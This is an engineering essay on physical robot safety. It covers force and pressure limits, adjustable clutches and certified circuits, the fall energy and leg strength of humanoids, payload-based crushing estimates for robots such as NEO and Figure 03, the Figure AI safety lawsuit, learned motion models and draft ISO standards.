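When a robot moves a patient, the task force acts directly on the person. Two arms under a 70 kg patient carry about 343 N each, far above the highest pressing limit. Yet if each arm supports 300 cm² of the body, the pressure is only about 1.1 N/cm². Limits devised for accidental contact in factories are a poor guide for this task. Zanella and colleagues point out that sustained contact has received little attention in standards, even though it can strain tissue and joints in ways that collision measures miss.

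A slow lift poses little danger of crushing a patient who has nothing above them, because the patient just rises. The greater danger is to other people, such as a carer whose hand could be pressed against the bed frame with at least 343 N by each arm. With a lower intrinsic force limit, the arms couldn't lift the patient.

### Limits changed on command

Letting the limit vary would remove the conflict but also give up the argument's third premise. A controller could stiffen a joint, raise a clutch's threshold or engage a stronger motor for the heavy part of a job, then return to a weaker setting, but only the highest setting would be intrinsic, as with an adjustable clutch.

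Knowing the task can make the lower force settings very useful. Jain and Kemp compared the force on a door handle with earlier measurements and stopped the robot when the two differed too much. This method detected locked doors, and doors blocked by a rigid obstacle, sooner and at lower force than two simpler methods. A robot that correctly identifies a cabinet could set its limit near 10 N. But if it mistakes the cabinet for a spring-loaded door, it may allow 60 N against anyone in the way.

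Detecting which body part is at risk could also allow the roughly tenfold gain in speed described earlier. But Zanella and colleagues note that most factories don't use systems that can do this, partly because the technology isn't reliable enough and partly because smaller firms prefer simpler, cheaper systems.

Slow softening is another weakness. The variable-stiffness joint with the knife took 450 milliseconds to soften, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 70 cm in that time. The robot therefore has to detect the person well before they come within reach.

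A robot holding something may also be unable to lower its limit far enough. The industrial arm in the clutch example needed 53.4 N·m just to hold its 6 kg load still, so it would drop the load if its clutch were set any lower. Even at that setting, the clutch torque and the weight together could press down at the hand with about 178 N. The controller can weaken the arm only after the arm has put the load down, or if springs carry the weight.

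Slow adjustment can be an advantage when the danger is a false command. In the Delft arm, the motor that resets the springs drives a screw with a pitch of 2.54 mm through a 66:1 gearbox. Moving the springs over their full 112 mm takes about 2,900 motor turns, or roughly 25 seconds at 7,000 revolutions per minute. A fault would therefore unbalance the arm gradually, giving people time to move away or an independent switch time to cut the power. Vermeulen and Wisse planned to calculate how fast this motor could safely move.

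### Can certified hardware set the limit?

Defenders of adjustable limits reply that the robot's main computer needn't set the limit. A separate circuit, or a pair of switches that check each other, can be simple enough for an engineer to analyse completely. Industry already relies on such circuits for emergency stops.

DGUV requires the safety functions of robots that limit their force by control to meet category 3 and performance level d of the machine-control standard ISO 13849-1. Category 3 means that no single fault may disable a safety function. Performance level d allows between one dangerous failure in ten million hours and one in a million. At the higher rate, a robot that runs 4,000 hours a year would average one dangerous failure every 250 years, and 10,000 such robots would have about 40 a year. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because a person would also have to be in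 the robot's way at that moment.

This reply is strong because purely mechanical limits also fail. Springs break, and the clutches tested at Université Laval slipped at up to 52% above their settings. A certified circuit that selects between two well-made clutches could be more dependable than a single clutch that nobody has checked for years.

However, the certified part can guarantee only that the limit responds to the signal, not that the signal is correct. If the signal comes from a camera that detects whether anyone is near, the arrangement is only as reliable as the camera and the software that interprets its images.

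Testing rules reflect this dependence. DGUV doesn't count limits on force or speed that aren't recognised safety functions, so testers must switch them off or assume the worst case. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object* (2021), a protocol from a European project on robot safety, also has testers switch off anything that isn't safety-rated. It calls for a separate test of every safety setting the program uses, and of each tool and workpiece. A robot with three settings, four workpieces and five likely points of contact could need 60 tests, compared with 20 for one fixed limit.

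DGUV also requires that nobody be able to change the limits in a way that creates a hazard. Changing them during setup requires holding down an enabling switch. The guide allows for robots whose limits can't be adjusted because the design itself is safe, but its only example is miniature robots.

The gap is smallest when a physical mechanism controls the change in force limit. Suppose a clutch stays at its low setting until a pin on the workbench pushes a plunger in the robot's wrist, and the pin can reach the plunger only when the tool is inside a fixture too narrow for a hand. A spring returns the clutch to its low setting as the tool leaves the fixture. No camera has to recognise a person, and no command can raise the threshold outside the fixture. This design suits a factory that repeats one operation thousands of times, but it would be of little use to a robot that has to open whichever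 door it comes to.

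## Humanoid and household robots

Makers of humanoid robots want one machine to do many jobs in buildings designed for people, so they can't rely on fixtures that suit a single task. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts humanoid shipments at about 2,500 in 2024 and a projected 82,000 in 2026. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) gives a lower 2026 projection of more than 50,000. Many of these robots have arms that move slowly and yield to a push. Such arms aren't enough to make a humanoid safe, because its heavy body can still fall over.

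### The energy of a fall

Suppose a robot topples like a stiff, uniform pole of mass m and height L, with its feet staying in place. Its centre of mass starts at half its height and ends near the floor, so

energy = m × g × L ÷ 2

For a height of 1.7 m, this gives about 250 J for a 30 kg robot and 500 J for a 60 kg robot. The DLR arm in the crash tests had about 8 J of kinetic energy at 2 m/s.

Not all of that energy goes into a person who is in the way. The top of a falling pole has an effective mass of m ÷ 3, and when it has sunk to height h its speed is

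speed = √(3 × g × (L − h))

The table applies the impact formulas to the upper jaw, which breaks at 660 N. In the first case, a 4 kg head is free to move and is 1.2 m above the floor, roughly head height for a seated adult. In the second, the head rests on the floor. A real jaw would break long before the force reached these values.

| Falling robot | Energy | Effective mass at the top | Force on a free jaw at 1.2 m | Force on a jaw against the floor |
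|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 kg, 1.7 m tall | 500 J | 20 kg | 2.2 kN | 10 kN |
| 30 kg, 1.7 m tall | 250 J | 10 kg | 2.1 kN | 7 kN |
| 23 kg, 1.07 m tall | 120 J | 8 kg | Out of reach | 5 kN |

Halving the robot's mass halves the energy but lowers the force on the seated person by only about 7%, because both robots are much heavier than a head. Making the robot shorter helps more. The 1.07 m robot can't fall onto a seated adult's head, though it can still fall on a toddler.

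Padding thick enough to prevent a fracture would be bulky. Keeping the force on the seated person's jaw below 660 N takes 6 to 7 cm of compression, and the jaw supplies less than 1 cm of that. A soft robot body could provide the rest around the robot's head and chest, but probably not at its hands and elbows.

These figures are rough. A real robot bends at the knees and hips, which can slow its head or send it in another direction, and it may put out its hands. But it may also be walking towards the person when it starts to fall.

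If a robot comes to rest on a person, its weight presses on them even with its motors off. A 30 kg robot weighs 294 N and a 60 kg robot 589 N, while ISO's guidance allows 140 N on a chest. The floor may carry most of that weight, but a small child or a frail adult might be unable to push the remaining weight off.

### Strong legs and the emergency stop

Weak motors are hardly an option for the legs. When a robot squats, its knees move forwards, away from the line along which its weight acts. If that distance is 25 cm, a 60 kg robot needs

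knee torque = 60 × 9.81 × 0.25 ≈ 147 N·m

The two knees share this torque in a squat, but one knee has to supply all of it on a stair, about 16 times the torque of the strongest joint in the Delft arm. If that knee closed on someone's hand 10 cm from its axis, it could press with nearly 1,500 N. Even a 30 kg robot's knee could press with more than 700 N.

Balancing springs worked well for arms but are a poor fit for legs. An arm always carries its own weight, but a leg carries the body only while its foot is on the ground. A spring strong enough to hold up the body would apply the same straightening torque to the leg whenever the foot lifted.

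Strong legs also help to prevent falls. If a 60 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.85 m above the ankles leans by 5 degrees, the ankles must supply about 44 N·m just to stop it from leaning further. If they can't, the robot has to take a quick step or fall. Limiting leg torque to make the legs safer therefore also makes falls more likely.

Cutting power usually makes an ordinary robot arm safer, but it makes a balancing robot collapse, because the robot needs active control to stay upright. Modeled as a rigid pole tipping about its base, a 1.7 m robot that starts 2 degrees off vertical hits the floor in about 1.5 seconds. Brakes that lock the joints would keep the knees from folding, but the whole robot could still topple, particularly if one foot was in the air.

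*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Agility Robotics' Digit 5 uses sensors and AI algorithms to watch for people, then avoids them, stops or lowers itself into a seated position. Sitting greatly reduces the distance it could fall. But sitting down is an active protection that requires working motors, power and software, so it can't help if the battery fails while the robot is standing.

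A wheeled base with a low centre of mass avoids most of the risk of falling because it stands without power. Stretch and Toyota's Human Support Robot are built this way. Toyota calculated that its robot carries at most 3.24 J of kinetic energy when it drives into something, about a hundredth of what a falling 30 kg humanoid carries. Such a robot can't climb stairs, but that seems a good trade for a household on one floor.

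### Four current robots

NEO, a household humanoid made by 1X, comes closest to the designs in the earlier sections. It weighs about 30 kg, has a soft polymer body, and moves its joints with tendons, which keep reflected inertia low. 1X says these features make NEO safe around people. At NEO's launch in October 2025, the company said the robot could carry 25 kg and lift up to 70 kg.

Those strength figures matter more for crushing than the soft body does. Suppose that two arms share the load equally and that no springs balance them. Like any unbalanced arm, each can then press down with twice the weight it holds:

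downward force per arm = payload × g

The table applies this to NEO and two larger robots, ignoring the weight of the arms. For comparison, it also includes Sprout, a small humanoid from Fauna Robotics with a soft exterior and limited joint torques.

| Robot | Mass | Payload | Drive | Downward force per arm, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1X NEO | 30 kg | 25 kg | Electric motors and tendons | 245 N |
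| Agility Digit 5 | – | 23 kg | – | 222 N |
| Figure 03 | 61 kg | 20 kg | Electric motors | 196 N |
| Fauna Sprout | 23 kg | – | Electric motors with limited torque | – |

By this estimate, the lightest of the three stronger robots can press the hardest. NEO and Digit 5 would exceed even the 220 N that DGUV's guide allows on a thigh, and Figure 03 would exceed the limits for the face, abdomen, chest and hands. The estimate would be too high if a robot rested the load against its chest or its maker had balanced the arms. It would be too low near the joints or when the arm is almost fully extended.

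NEO's 70 kg lift implies strong legs and a strong grip, but it doesn't necessarily mean that each arm can press with a force equal to the weight of 35 kg. A robot can lift a heavy object with its legs while its arms hang almost straight, and arms in that position need little torque to hold a load.

All the masses and payloads are the makers' own figures. 1X and Figure launched their robots without publishing a measured force for contact with a person, so a buyer can't compare either robot with ISO's limits. Figure lists a walking speed of 1.2 m/s for Figure 03, but walking speed doesn't limit how fast a hand can swing. Sprout's limited torques sound like the right approach for a robot near people, but judging them requires knowing the torque limit and the mechanism that enforces it.

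Useful force data would include the sustained pressing force at several points on the arm, the peak force at the hand's highest possible speed, and the force with which the knees and elbows close. A laboratory could measure all of these with the devices it already uses for cobots.

### The Figure AI lawsuit

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the Californian humanoid robot company Figure AI, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives. *Engineer says he was fired after warning* (Ngo, 2025) reports that one of his warnings was that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull.

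The blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* describes the complaint in more detail. Gruendel says the Figure 02, Figure 03's predecessor, produced forces more than 20 times the human pain threshold in impact tests. He also says a malfunctioning robot punched a gash about 6 mm deep into a stainless-steel refrigerator beside an employee. He accuses the company of dropping a plan to certify its emergency stop and of removing a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

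The figure of 20 times the pain threshold is hard to check without knowing which threshold he used. The limit in ISO's guidance for pressing on a face is 65 N, and 20 times that is 1,300 N, about twice the force that breaks an upper jaw. The limit for a brief blow to a hand is 280 N, and 20 times that is 5,600 N. In cadaver studies, the frontal bone fractured at 2,000 to 3,000 N when the contact area was small, so the claim about skulls is plausible over much of the range from 1,300 to 5,600 N. Such forces wouldn't be remarkable, because by the impact formulas a rigid 4 kg arm needs to move at only a few metres per second to reach them.

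Gruendel says Figure cited a "change in business direction" when it dismissed him on 2 September 2025, weeks after a raise and a good review. A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were "falsehoods" it would disprove at trial. In June 2025, Gruendel had publicly praised the company's "safety-forward approach" in a post about its battery.

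No court has yet tried any of the claims, according to *Leader spotlight*, a profile of Figure's founder published by Modern Robotics & A.I. on 6 December 2026. *Meet Figure AI*, a brief online news summary, reports that Figure has counter-sued, but the profile doesn't mention this, so it should be confirmed in the court record.

A trial might not settle how hard the robot can hit. Gruendel is suing for retaliation and wrongful termination, and a court could rule on the reason for his dismissal without measuring any forces. Figure has melted down most of its Figure 02 robots to protect details of its hardware, which would make independent tests of that model difficult. Results from that model wouldn't necessarily apply to the company's newer robots, which have softer coverings.

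### When a learned model chooses the motion

An industrial robot usually repeats a path an engineer programmed. Testers can follow that path, find the places where the robot might trap someone, and measure the force at each. Figure's robots instead run Helix, a learned model that turns camera images and spoken instructions into movements. A new room or request can produce a movement nobody has seen, so testers can't list every path in advance.

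Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that, by Figure's own count, its Helix 2.5 model completed 237 of 420 household trials, or 56%, in 30 homes where it had not trained. Most failures in such trials are probably harmless, such as a cup left on the table, but the success rate doesn't show which failures could hurt someone, or how badly.

A robot with a high average success rate can still make many errors. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% of them right would make 100 mistakes a day. If only one movement in a million were dangerous, a single robot would make a dangerous movement about every 100 days, and a fleet of 10,000 robots would make about 100 a day.

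Testing can support a claim that errors are rare, but it takes a long time. As a rule of thumb, to show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in n hours, a robot must run for about 3n hours without one. Showing a rate below one dangerous command per million hours would take about three million hours, or 750 robots running 4,000 hours each. A software update could change the robot's behaviour and make the result outdated. The result would also apply only to conditions like those in the test, and homes vary a lot. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, lists children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects, and warns that a polished demonstration is no evidence about rare situations.

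Engineers can rely on a hardware limit without estimating how often the model makes mistakes. The Delft arm presses with about 21 N at the hand whether the command comes from an engineer, a model making a mistake or an attacker. Engineers can check that force by measuring one arm thoroughly and inspecting the others for defects, and software updates don't change it.

A household robot can still do harm when its force and speed are tightly limited. A weak arm can pour boiling water on someone or hand them the wrong pills. Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home where a humanoid serves coffee and makes beds. Small motors would protect a resident from a crushing grip but not from a scald, so the learned model would still need its own safeguards.

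### The case for sensing instead

Many humanoid makers focus mainly on detecting people early. Generative Bionics, an Italian company, covers its humanoid Gene.01 with a skin that senses touch, force, temperature and nearby objects. The Lithuanian news site Lrytas reports in *Pristatytas robotas su „oda“, galinčia užkirsti kelią nelaimei* (2026) that, according to the company, the skin lets the robot detect a person before contact and slow down or change its movement. According to Robotics & Automation News, the company combines this skin with safety-critical control systems that are independent of the robot's AI.

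There is a good argument for this approach. Weak motors can't hold up a humanoid or stop it from falling on a child. Only working control can keep it on its feet or steer its fall away from someone. Sensing also lets a strong robot do heavy work when nobody is near, and it can help with hazards that a force limit doesn't cover, such as a hot pan. Research has moved in a similar direction. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found an emphasis on avoiding collisions through several kinds of sensing, along with compliant mechanisms and control that tolerates faults and falls.

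Sensing before contact also avoids the main weakness of reacting after it, which is that a controller has only 3 to 5 milliseconds to act once a hard blow to the head has begun. If the robot's skin detects a person 20 cm away and the controller needs 50 milliseconds to respond, an arm moving at 2 m/s covers 10 cm before it starts to brake. Stopping an effective mass of 4 kg in the remaining 10 cm takes an average force of 80 N, which a moderately strong arm can supply. With a detection range of only 10 cm, the arm would reach the person at full speed.

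The result of that calculation depends heavily on range and delay, and on the skin having no gaps. The calculation also leaves out the rest of the robot's body. A humanoid that stops its arm abruptly has to absorb the reaction through its legs, and an evasive step can make it collide with another person.

There is no evidence yet from real workplaces for Gene.01. Its developer plans the first tests in a working shipyard, with the shipbuilder Fincantieri, in the first quarter of 2027, and a commercial launch between 2028 and 2030. Agility has more experience, since its robots already work for companies including Amazon and Toyota, but even years without an injury would partly reflect how often people came close to the robots.

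The strongest argument for sensing is that an independent, certified circuit can cap a joint's speed or torque regardless of the learned model's commands. But on a humanoid, such a circuit can't determine on its own when it is safe to cut power, because that depends on whether the robot is standing, what it is carrying and who is underneath.

It is probably better to make a humanoid's arms and legs safe in different ways. Arms that only have to fold laundry and open cabinets can have motors so weak that, in most postures, no command makes them dangerous. The legs have to be strong, so their safety has to come from certified control, a low body weight and a short or foldable body. Most makers advertise arms that carry 20 kg or more, which gives up the safety of weak motors.

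### Standards in late 2026

ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or balance on wheels. It was still in development in December 2026, when Robotics & Automation News reported that international safety standards specifically for humanoids were unfinished. Its hardest problem is the emergency stop, because removing power, as the usual rule requires, can create a hazard by making the robot fall.

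ISO 25785-1 is for industrial settings, so it won't define what is safe in a home. ISO 13482 is more applicable there. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servants, devices that assist a person's movement, and machines that carry people. ISO has drafted a revision that widens the scope to service robots in general, such as those that clean shops or deliver goods in hospitals, but a standard that broad has to treat balancing humanoids as one case among many.

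Humanoids may go on sale before either document is ready. In October 2026, Koetsier expected humanoids to leave their safety cages within 18 months, and said the standards for robots without fences were nowhere near ready. Sárosi found that standards lag behind the technology, and that researchers study them less often than physical safety. In the meantime, makers could adapt the maximum-force test for Class I robots in ISO 10218-1 and publish the results for their humanoids' arms. They would need a separate test for falls, with the power cut while the robot is standing, walking and carrying its heaviest load.
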